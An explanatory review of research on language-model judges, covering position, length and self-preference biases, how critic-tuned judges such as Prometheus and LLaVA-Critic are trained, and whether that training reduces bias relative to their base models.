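# Critic training and judging bias: whether trained judges are less biased or only as good as their base models

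## What a trained critic is and how judging bias is measured

In research on language models, a judge is a model that grades other models' answers. It reads a question with one or more answers and returns a score or picks the better answer, often with a short explanation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and "LLM-as-a-judge" became the usual name for it. They collected votes on pairs of chatbot answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had several models judge the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The voters earned a dollar for each question they judged, and model judges became common largely because they remove that cost.

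Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to compare a new version of a model with the old one. Judges can also be used in training, where a judge scores a model's attempts and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the judge prefers long answers, training pushes the model towards long answers too. A judge can also work as a verifier, picking the best of many candidate answers to one question. Judges are also used in oversight, which means supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that crowd workers under time pressure make mistakes on intricate proofs and code, and may prefer an answer because it is longer or merely sounds right. If a model judges such work in place of people, its own errors matter more, since nobody is well placed to notice them.

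### Prompted judges and critic-tuned judges

The simplest judge is a general-purpose chat model with an instruction. The default prompt used by Zheng and colleagues includes, among other things, a request to avoid position bias. Such requests seem to do little. With a shorter prompt that omitted them and the request for an explanation, the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%. GPT-3.5's share fell more, from 46.2% to 38.8%.

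A critic-tuned judge is a model that has been trained further on examples of evaluation, usually written critiques that end in a score or a verdict. Examples include Prometheus, a family of judges for text, and LLaVA-Critic, which judges answers about images. Its base model is the checkpoint (the saved state of a model) from which this further training started. That checkpoint has usually learned to follow instructions already, whereas elsewhere "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining.

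Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the job of a judge that compares two answers as a mapping:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Here Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the two answers, C is an optional written explanation and V is the verdict. Each training example contains Q, R₁, R₂ and a correct verdict, V\*. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model, the teacher, writes critiques and verdicts for each input. The developers keep the ones whose verdict matches V\* and train the judge to reproduce them. Direct preference optimisation also uses the teacher's incorrect judgments, training the judge to make a correct judgment more probable relative to an incorrect one. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher text because the judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches V\*.

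In their basic form, none of these recipes is designed to reduce bias. If bias falls, it is because biased verdicts often differ from V\*, or because the critic learned from a less biased teacher.

Judges of both kinds work in two formats. Pointwise judging gives a single answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. Pairwise judging picks the better of two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed. Ranking many models pairwise takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scoring takes fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The format also determines which biases can appear. A pointwise judge can't favour the answer shown first, because it sees only one answer at a time.

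### The biases and their tests

A judging bias is a systematic effect on a verdict of something that should not affect it. The best-known is position bias, in which a judge prefers whichever answer comes first. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 open-ended questions in their MT-Bench set twice, then asked judges to compare the two nearly equivalent answers in both orders. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave the same verdict in both orders in only 23.8% of cases and favoured the first answer in 75.0%. This is a hard test, since people sometimes could not tell the answers apart either. Consistency figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers differ in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts stayed the same after the swap 98.8% of the time.

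The term "position sensitivity" is used for two different measures. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report both a flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, and a position bias, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first slot. A judge that flips at random on hard pairs has a high flip rate but no position bias. Among the 21 general-purpose models they tested in March and April 2026, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Qwen 3 8B also reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly on repeated runs of the same prompts (0.992 on a scale with a maximum of 1). High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a model that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run.

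Verbosity bias means favouring the longer answer when it is no better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased copy before the original, so that five points became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%.

Newer results disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and got values below 0.011 for all 21 models, though they used one set of instructions throughout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five models that judge answers about images and found them more vulnerable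 to a wordier version of the same answer than to a change of order. The methods may explain part of the disagreement, because the correlation can be near zero across answers of naturally different lengths even when a judge prefers a padded copy of an answer to the original.

Self-preference is harder to measure. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. As a judge, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues declined to call this a bias because they had little data and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rank its own text higher because the text is better. Only the preference that remains after accounting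 for quality counts as bias, so the test needs an outside measure of quality.

A judge can also show bias by not changing its score when it should. Lee and colleagues gave judges an image, a question and an answer to score from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one. The score should fall because the image no longer supports the answer. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, they compute (y − ŷ)/(y − 1), count any rise as zero, and average over cases. A judge that goes from 9 to 5 gets 0.5, and one that stays at 9 gets 0. For changes that should make no difference, such as adding a redundant caption, they measure how little the score moves. Both measures are needed because a judge that gives every answer a 7 is perfectly stable under redundant captions but also fails to lower its score when the image is missing.

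None of these numbers measures judging accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, either a human preference or a checked correct answer. Order consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after a swap, can rise without accuracy rising. When Zheng and colleagues put three examples of good judgments into GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human voters stayed about the same. In GPT-3.5, the examples partly shifted the bias from the first answer to the second, as the share of pairs in which it favoured the first fell from 50.0% to 16.2% and the share in which it favoured the second rose from 1.2% to 28.7%.

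Accuracy figures also depend on how ties are counted. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a Cohen's κ of only about 0.48. Cohen's κ is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but with their own chance level of one third for MT-Bench, 85% agreement gives a κ of about 0.78. Most of the remaining gap between 0.78 and 0.48 probably arises because their agreement figure excludes the pairs that humans called a tie, while κ apparently includes them.

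### Two hypotheses about training

One hypothesis is that critic training makes a model less biased, so that the order, length or authorship of the answers affects its verdicts less than before training. Singh and colleagues present this as the common view in the field, where fine-tuned judges are reputed to match larger prompted models while being more robust to common biases.

The competing hypothesis is that a trained judge's reliability reflects its base model. Lee and colleagues reach this view after testing LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, the image-judging member of the Prometheus family. They write that critique data do not resolve most of the vulnerability to bias, so the capabilities of the base models "remain fundamentally important". On a strict reading, the base model's capability predicts the judge's reliability, and the choice of critique data hardly matters.

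Both claims can be partly true because they are mostly about different things. Critique data can plausibly teach a judge to treat the two slots alike and to end with a verdict in the right format, even if the model knows no more chemistry than before. But it would need to know more chemistry to tell which of two chemistry derivations is correct. Lee and colleagues report some support for both claims. The critic-tuned judges did better than the researchers expected of the base models, but still had most of the weaknesses.

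The second hypothesis may hold for accuracy but not for bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds judging bias widespread "regardless of base model capability", including in strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Norman and colleagues' tests, frontier models generally had less position bias, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had more than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.083 against 0.013), even though it was far better at picking the objectively correct answer.

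The most direct way to tell the hypotheses apart is to compare a judge with its own starting checkpoint. Critic training is then the only difference if the prompt and scoring stay the same, which they often do not. Zheng and colleagues tried this early on with Vicuna-13B, an open chat model of their own. Before critic training, it gave consistent verdicts on 11.2% to 16.2% of pairs, depending on the prompt, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs did not follow the required format. After training on 20,000 human votes, its consistency was 65.0% and it made no format errors. But the training had also turned the model into a classifier that can output only three labels, so it cannot make format errors, and some of the gain in consistency must come from that. A checkpoint can also become more consistent without critic training if it is allowed to reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*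 (2025) reports that Qwen 3 4B's consistency in a verbosity test rose from 73.86 to 83.48 with its thinking mode on.

Training several base models the same way is a stronger test of the second hypothesis, that trained judges are only as good as their base models. Singh and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using the same data and recipes for each. If the base model sets the limit, the trained judges should rank in the same order as their base models, with roughly the same gaps between them. If the training matters more, those gaps should shrink.

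Comparing a trained judge with a newer untrained model shows whether critic training is worth doing in practice, but it explains the least about the effect of training, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and nearly everything else. The scores may not be comparable either. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 matches the correct label on 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs, with one judgment per pair. The best critic-tuned judge that Tan and colleagues tested on those pairs scored 57.43%, under a rule that requires the judge's verdict to hold up with the two answers shown in both orders.

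### A 30-point gain with no new knowledge

Suppose a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Suppose also that a judge picks the right answer regardless of order on a share k of the pairs, and always picks the first answer on the rest. It is right in one order and wrong in the other on each of the remaining pairs, so they all count as failures and its score is k.

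If training removes only the position bias, the judge gets no better at telling which answer is right. But on the pairs it cannot decide, it now picks the same answer in both orders. Half of these guesses are right, so the score rises from k to k + (1 − k)/2. With k = 0.40, it goes from 40% to 70%.

A judge that guesses independently in each order is right both times on a quarter of the pairs it guesses on, so it scores 25% if it guesses on every pair. Tan and colleagues give 50% as the level of random guessing, but under the both-orders rule a judge that guesses on every pair reaches 50% only if it picks the same response in both orders.

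The table adds two other measures and one more judge. Its figures apply when there are no ties and the right answer comes first half the time.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Right in a single order | Same verdict after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows 40%, otherwise picks the first answer | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise flips a coin each time | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Knows 40%, otherwise guesses consistently | 70% | 70% | 100% |
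| Knows 70%, otherwise picks the first answer | 70% | 85% | 70% |

The judge in the last row has learned a great deal and still picks the first answer whenever it is unsure. It has the same both-orders score as the consistent guesser, which has learned nothing about the questions, but the two differ in the other two columns. Accuracy in a single order equals the both-orders score plus half the share of pairs on which the verdict flips. If there are no ties or unreadable verdicts, readers can therefore work out the rest from a published both-orders score and consistency rate.

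A consistent guess must be based on something in the answers themselves, and relying on it may be another bias. In JudgeBench, correct answers average 562 tokens (word pieces) and incorrect ones 561, so a judge that chose the longer answer whenever it was unsure would probably be right about half the time. It would gain most or all of the 30 points by replacing position bias with verbosity bias.

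Tan and colleagues report a real judge that comes close to the first row. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model of Prometheus2-7b, judged 350 pairs in both orders under a plain prompt. It picked the first answer in 624 of the 700 trials and scored 7.43%. A judge has to pick the second answer once to be right in both orders, so this model could not have scored above 76 out of 350, or 22%, however well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. Prometheus2-7b scored 34.86% on the same pairs. (The paper's side-by-side comparison gives 38.31%, which is its score on the knowledge questions alone.) Prometheus2-7b picked the first answer 395 times and the second 232 times, so the training weakened the tendency to pick the first answer. The 27-point gain in accuracy does not by itself show whether the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the base model's score did not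 measure that ability.

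## How critique datasets are made and which biases they pass on

Training Prometheus2-7b to reproduce GPT-4's critiques weakened its preference for the first answer. Who decides the scores in such data can affect a judge's bias, as can the way developers balance and order the examples. The training recipes for the best-known critic-tuned judges differ a lot on these points.

### Prometheus: answers written to fit a score

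Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *PROMETHEUS*, set out to build an open judge that scores a single answer from 1 to 5 on a criterion the user supplies, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss. Their critique dataset, the Feedback Collection, came about in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand. A rubric names a criterion and describes what an answer must be like to earn each score.
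2. GPT-4 read four of these at a time, invented new ones and paraphrased them, until there were 1,000.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that a user might give a chatbot, each with a reference answer that deserves a 5. That made 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score, along with feedback explaining the score. That made 100,000 examples.

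In step 4, the prompt gives GPT-4 a score, such as 3, and asks for an answer that would earn that score. The labels therefore record the score GPT-4 was aiming for, which its answer doesn't always merit. When Kim, Shin and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers of this kind afresh, its scores had a Pearson correlation of about 0.74 with the intended ones (1 would be perfect linear agreement). Prometheus reached 0.86. The researchers call it natural for a model to beat GPT-4 on the kind of data it trained on. Prometheus may have learned to recognise how GPT-4 writes when it is deliberately producing a weaker answer, which is of little use for grading answers from other sources.

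The table outlines one example, from a test set that the researchers built in the same way.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Answer to grade | An explanation that uses terms such as "biochemical reaction" and "chloroplasts", with chemical formulas |
| Reference answer | An answer by GPT-4 that deserves a 5 |
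| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the answer? (with a description of each score) |
| Feedback | The explanation is decent, but the technical terms could confuse a non-expert, and a simpler analogy should have come first |
| Score | 3 |

The judge takes the first four parts as input and learns to write the last two. It writes the feedback, then a fixed marker, then the score. GPT-4 had instructions to end each piece of feedback with the overall score, so the number after the marker mostly repeats a decision the judge has already made in the text. The judge's base models were Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B, open chat models from Meta.

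Two choices in the data were meant to prevent bias. Each score from 1 to 5 has the same number of examples, so the data doesn't push the judge towards a particular score. The prompt also required each answer to have as many sentences as the reference answer, and most answers were about 200 tokens long whatever their score.

### Prometheus 2: pairs of answers and merged weights

Prometheus learned only pointwise judging. *PROMETHEUS 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, reused the Feedback Collection to add pairwise judging. The five answers to each instruction form ten pairs, and the answer with the higher intended score wins each pair, so no judge is needed to reach the verdict. A newer version of GPT-4 then received each pair and its winner, and wrote a comparison explaining why that answer was better. Five annotators checked 200 of these comparisons and found 99.5%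 coherent with the verdict.

The resulting Preference Collection has 200,000 examples, and answer A wins in exactly half of them. That total equals ten pairs for each of 20,000 instructions, so each pair apparently appears only once, in one order. In four of the ten pairs, the answers' scores differ by only one point, and there are no ties.

Kim, Suk and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, one on each dataset, and merged them into one. They did this with both Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The simplest way to merge is a weighted average:

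θ_final = α · θ_d + (1 − α) · θ_p

Here θ_d is the weights (the learned numbers) of the judge that scores single answers, θ_p is those of the pairwise judge, and α is the first judge's share in the merge. With α = 0.5, each merged weight is the plain average of the two originals. The settings listed for Prometheus2-7b produce this average, but elsewhere the researchers write that they used a variant called DARE-Linear, and the published scores match that variant. DARE-Linear takes the changes that training made to the base model's weights, resets a random part of them to zero, enlarges the rest to compensate and then combines them. The choice of method made little difference on four pointwise benchmarks, where the average correlation with reference scores was 0.660 with DARE-Linear and 0.652 with the plain average.

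Merging worked better than training one model on both datasets. A 7B judge trained only on single answers had an average correlation of 0.539 with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks. Adding the pairwise data to its training lowered this to 0.485, while merging raised it to 0.624. (The last figure should probably be about 0.610, because the comparison seems to use the larger model's score for one benchmark.) On pairwise benchmarks, merging barely helped the 7B model, which reached 73.5% accuracy against 73.1% with joint training, but it raised the Mixtral model's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.2%.

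Merging two judges seems to help because it combines the two formats, rather than because averaging cancels the judges' random errors. When Kim, Suk and colleagues merged two judges trained on the same format with different random seeds, performance fell slightly. They say they cannot explain why merging works.

### Judges for answers about images

Prometheus-Vision applies the Prometheus approach to images. According to *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Prometheus-Vision was trained on 15,000 rubrics generated by a GPT model and 150,000 pieces of feedback from GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Its base model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that answers questions about images.

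Xiong and colleagues trained their own model, LLaVA-Critic, on a more mixed collection of 113,000 examples covering 46,000 images. Of these examples, 72,782 are pointwise. The questions come from eight public datasets, including medical images and images full of text, and the answers come mostly from a collection of outputs by 12 models. The grading instructions follow seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as judge. Where those instructions called for reference answers, GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4V, supplied them. GPT-4o then gave each answer a score and a justification. This reverses the Prometheus recipe, since the answer exists first and the label is the teacher model's assessment of it.

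The other 40,100 examples are pairs of answers. GPT-4V's ratings decided the verdict for 25,000 pairs, including 5,000 ties, and human preferences or corrections decided it for the remaining 15,100. GPT-4o wrote all the reasons, so for the human-labelled pairs it was explaining verdicts that came from people. In one example, two answers describe a small train with four red cars, and the critique prefers the answer that gives the right number of cars over the one that says there are six.

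| Judge | Base model | Critique data | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus | Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B | 100,000 scored answers | GPT-4 |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | The same 100,000, plus 200,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| Prometheus-Vision | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 150,000 pieces of feedback | GPT-4V |
| LLaVA-Critic | LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 72B | 72,782 scored answers, 40,100 pairs | GPT-4o, with some verdicts from GPT-4V or people |

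### What the training loss rewards

All of this data feeds into the standard loss for language models, cross-entropy. For an input x and a target text y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is small when the judge gives a high probability to the next token of the teacher's text. Prometheus and LLaVA-Critic both compute the loss on the explanation and the score or verdict, but not on the prompt. When Kim, Shin and colleagues included the instruction in the loss, the judge got worse.

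The loss has one term for each token, so when a 150-token critique is followed by a one-token score, all but one of the terms depend on the critique's wording. A judge can predict most of the tokens well by learning the style of GPT-4's critiques. An example from Kim, Shin and colleagues suggests that a judge can learn this style without learning to score accurately. A C++ program was supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but its loop overwrites the search word, so it counts every word. GPT-4 pointed this out and gave the program a 3. Prometheus wrote a fluent paragraph praising the program's correctness and error handling, and gave it a 5.

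The loss does not compare the judge's verdict on a pair with its verdict on the same pair in reverse order, so whether training reduces position bias depends on the data. Suppose that a judge cannot tell which of two answers is better, and that the first answer wins in half of the training pairs. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss on the verdict is −½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1), or about 1.20. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, which is the minimum, so balanced labels push the judge away from a strong preference for one position. If the first answer won 70% of the time instead, the best probability would be 0.7, and training would teach the judge a position bias.

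But balanced labels do little about a weak preference. If a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.51 in pairs it can't decide, its average loss is 0.6933, against 0.6931 at 0.5, so training has almost no effect on a difference this small. If the judge then always gives its likelier verdict, it still picks the first answer in all of those pairs. Balance alone can therefore make a judge's preference for the first answer much weaker without changing many verdicts. Showing each pair in both orders would at least make the order uninformative for every pair, whereas balanced labels do so only on average.

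Xiong and colleagues describe no such swapping of answer order in the pairwise data for LLaVA-Critic. When they used the judge to rank five answers to the same question, they ran it on all 20 ordered pairs "to mitigate order-related variance". They calculated each answer's total by adding its relative scores when it was second and subtracting its rivals' relative scores when it was first and they were second, so a constant bonus for the second position cancels out. This precaution suggests that the trained judge was still sensitive to order.

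In the Feedback Collection, longer answers don't score higher, so a judge trained on it gains nothing by rewarding length. But few of the answers are much longer than the reference answer, so the judge gets little training in how to score one padded to twice the reference's length. Kim, Shin and colleagues found no sign that Prometheus favoured longer answers on two test sets, but they note that neither set contained answers written to exploit length bias. They leave open whether fine-tuned judges inherit the length bias of other model judges.

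### Which parts of the data matter

Kim, Shin and colleagues retrained Prometheus 7B several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time, to see what each one contributes. The first two columns of figures give the correlation between the model's scores and the intended scores, first on rubrics from the training data and then on new ones. The last column gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, a separate set of 80 prompts.

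| Training data | Known rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Leaving out the written feedback hurts the judge's performance a lot on the in-distribution test but not much on Vicuna Bench. This may be because the feedback mainly helps the judge reproduce how GPT-4 grades answers that GPT-4 itself wrote to be flawed. Leaving out the rubric has the opposite pattern, hurting performance least where the judge has seen the criterion before.

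Kim, Shin and colleagues explain that a reference answer spares the judge from having to solve the task itself, so it only has to compare the response with the reference. This matters for the hypothesis that a judge is only as good as its base model, because the reference supplies some of the capability the base model may lack. Trained judges also come to rely on it. When Kim, Suk and colleagues removed the reference answer, correlation with human scores fell from 0.374 to 0.331 for the untrained Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 0.545 to 0.425 for Prometheus2-7b. The trained judge was still ahead, but its drop was nearly three times as large. With the Mixtral models, the drop was 0.009 before training and 0.144 after.

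The variety of rubrics may matter too. Kim, Shin and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 30,000 examples from the existing FLASK dataset, which used only 12 broad rubrics, such as factuality and readability. On new rubrics, this judge reached a correlation of 0.454, against 0.860 for Prometheus 13B. On FLASK's own test set, it reached 0.517, against 0.467 for Prometheus. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rubric variety, because the FLASK examples were also fewer and contained grades for answers from 15 real models, whereas the 0.860 for Prometheus comes from answers that GPT-4 wrote on request. The results do suggest that each judge does best on data like its own training data.

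More data of the same general kind adds little. Xiong and colleagues trained an earlier version of LLaVA-Critic-7B on 53,000 examples from fewer sources. Using the full 113,000 examples raised the average correlation with GPT-4o from 0.712 to 0.732, and agreement with human preferences, excluding ties, from 69.2% to 72.2%. They conclude that larger and more diverse data are necessary, but the experiment changed size and diversity together, and both gains are small compared with what the first 53,000 examples had already achieved.

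### What a judge can inherit from its teacher

If a teacher's scores are biased, a judge that reproduces them perfectly has the same bias and a low training loss. The size of this risk depends on where the labels come from. In LLaVA-Critic's pointwise data, GPT-4o assigns the scores, so any bias it has toward long or confident answers becomes part of the training target. The main pointwise test then measures agreement with GPT-4o, so sharing that bias raises the judge's result. In the Prometheus datasets, the label is the score GPT-4 was trying to match when it wrote the answer, so its biases as a judge affect the labels less. They can still enter the data through the feedback it writes and through what it treats as a bad answer.

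Nine crowd workers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. Kim, Shin and colleagues suggest that Prometheus became critical because it was trained only to evaluate. Balancing the scores prevents one bias on the training data, but it may also have contributed to this harshness. Four out of five training answers were written to fall short of a 5, so the judge may have learned to find flaws and would then be too harsh on a set of mostly good answers.

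The data may also pass on a preference for the teacher's style. GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Collection's reference answers under the instruction that they look "like how a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally answer". It wrote the bad answers too, so authorship alone doesn't raise a score, but an answer in GPT-4's usual style is by construction a 5. LLaVA-Critic's data carries a similar risk, because GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and scored other models' answers, some of them against those references.

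A judge trained on a teacher model's critiques may favour other models that learned from the same teacher. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, refer to preference leakage, a term from a 2025 paper by Li, Sun and colleagues for a judge's preference for models trained on text from the judge or a related model. One way to test for it is to have two judges each write the training answers for a different small model, then have both judges compare the two models' outputs. If each judge gives the model trained on its answers more wins than the other judge does, the training data are the likely cause, because neither judge wrote the outputs it is grading.

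To avoid preference leakage, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as reference judges and tested only models from other families. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers in one experiment, they removed it from the reference judges for that experiment. Evaluations of critic-tuned judges seldom have this separation. Prometheus, for example, was trained on data from GPT-4, and several of its benchmarks measure how well it agrees with GPT-4.

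A critic-tuned judge normally writes critiques, not answers, so its self-preference could mean favouring answers from its base model, its teacher or other models trained on the teacher's outputs.

### Measuring self-preference

To separate self-preference from quality, Chen and colleagues compare the judge with the three reference judges, whose majority verdict stands in for true quality. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and a rival's, and let b be the bonus that the judge gives itself. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

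DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The DBG score is calculated as the share of wins that a judge gives its own answers minus the share that the reference judges give them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers 52.3% of wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the reference judges gave them 54.5%. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated its own answers. Comparing its verdicts only with those of Llama, which gave Qwen's answers 50.0% of wins, would have suggested self-preference. The reference judges are a reasonable but imperfect standard, and on 100 pairs they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

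Larger models show less bias on this measure. When Qwen2.5-Instruct models judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the DBG score was 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5B parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are fairer because they are better at judging quality.

But a judge can get a high DBG score because it judges poorly, even if it has no preference for its own answers. If a weak model's answers win 10% of the time according to the reference judges, and it judges by flipping a coin, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 40 points. A strong model whose answers win more than half the time would get a negative score by flipping a coin. More accurate judging probably explains some of the apparent fall in bias as models get larger, and it would also explain some of the drop if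 a critic-tuned judge scored lower than its base model.

The most relevant experiment for critic training is one in which Chen and colleagues gave two models the same training data. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations, and had each judge its own answers against the other's. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The official chat versions, which Meta and Alibaba trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. (The paper's text labels both the starting models and the official chat versions "Instruct". Since the experiment starts from pretrained models, the figures of 10.5 and 2.1 most likely belong to those.)

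UltraChat is chat data and contains no critiques, so the drop happened without any critic training. The models served as both judges and writers, and training on the same conversations probably made their answers more alike, which gives either judge less reason to prefer one over another. Testing whether the judges themselves became fairer would require keeping the old answers and changing only the judge. Critic training usually changes only the judge, so it may not bring the same benefit.

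Style seems to account for part of the preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two pretrained Llama models in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B model. But the scores may also have fallen because the rewriting improved the weaker answers, in which case a judge choosing at random would appear to show less self-preference than before.

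Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid mistaking coin-flipping for self-preference. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, and compared only answers whose average scores were within 0.25 of each other. On such pairs, a coin-flipping judge picks itself half the time, as an unbiased judge would. To remove other biases, they subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that excluded the judge's own answers. They also tested only judges that had picked the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more.

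The claim that the answers in a pair are equally good is the weak point. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

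Yang and colleagues report that, once incompetent judges are screened out, advanced capabilities are often uncorrelated with low self-preference, or even negatively correlated with it. Several of the strongest models recognised quality well and still favoured themselves. Chen and colleagues had already found something similar with reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a DBG score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model built on the same pretrained model. If this holds for critic-tuned judges too, a stronger base model would make a judge more accurate but not less biased.

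Changing the prompt may help more. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers one dimension at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, and self-preference fell by 31.5% on average without any training. Prometheus also judges on a stated criterion, so part of any advantage it has over its base model could come from this format.

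## Text judges compared with their own base models

The Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) papers report scores for both the trained judges and their base models. Most of these scores measure agreement with GPT-4 or people, so they mix bias and ability in one number. The table shows the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores before and after critic training, on three sets of chatbot answers.

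| Base model → judge | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B → Prometheus 7B | 0.175 → 0.457 | 0.132 → 0.293 | 0.271 → 0.367 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B → Prometheus 13B | 0.211 → 0.466 | −0.020 → 0.473 | 0.265 → 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-7b | 0.486 → 0.666 | 0.284 → 0.548 | 0.448 → 0.617 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct → Prometheus2-8x7b | 0.566 → 0.685 | 0.551 → 0.665 | 0.483 → 0.659 |

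The first two rows come from Kim, Shin and colleagues and the last two from Kim, Suk and colleagues, who used a newer version of GPT-4 as the reference. Every judge agrees with GPT-4 more than its base model does. Because GPT-4 was also the teacher, the judges could have gained just by imitating it. But FLASK also has human scores, and the two Prometheus 2 models' correlation with those rose by 0.17 and 0.14, about as much as their correlation with GPT-4. Format errors don't explain the gains either, because Kim, Suk and colleagues reran each untrained model until it gave a readable score.

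The main result for the first Prometheus was a correlation of 0.897 with human scores on 45 answers. There is no matching figure for Llama-2-Chat without the judge training, so the result can't show what that training added.

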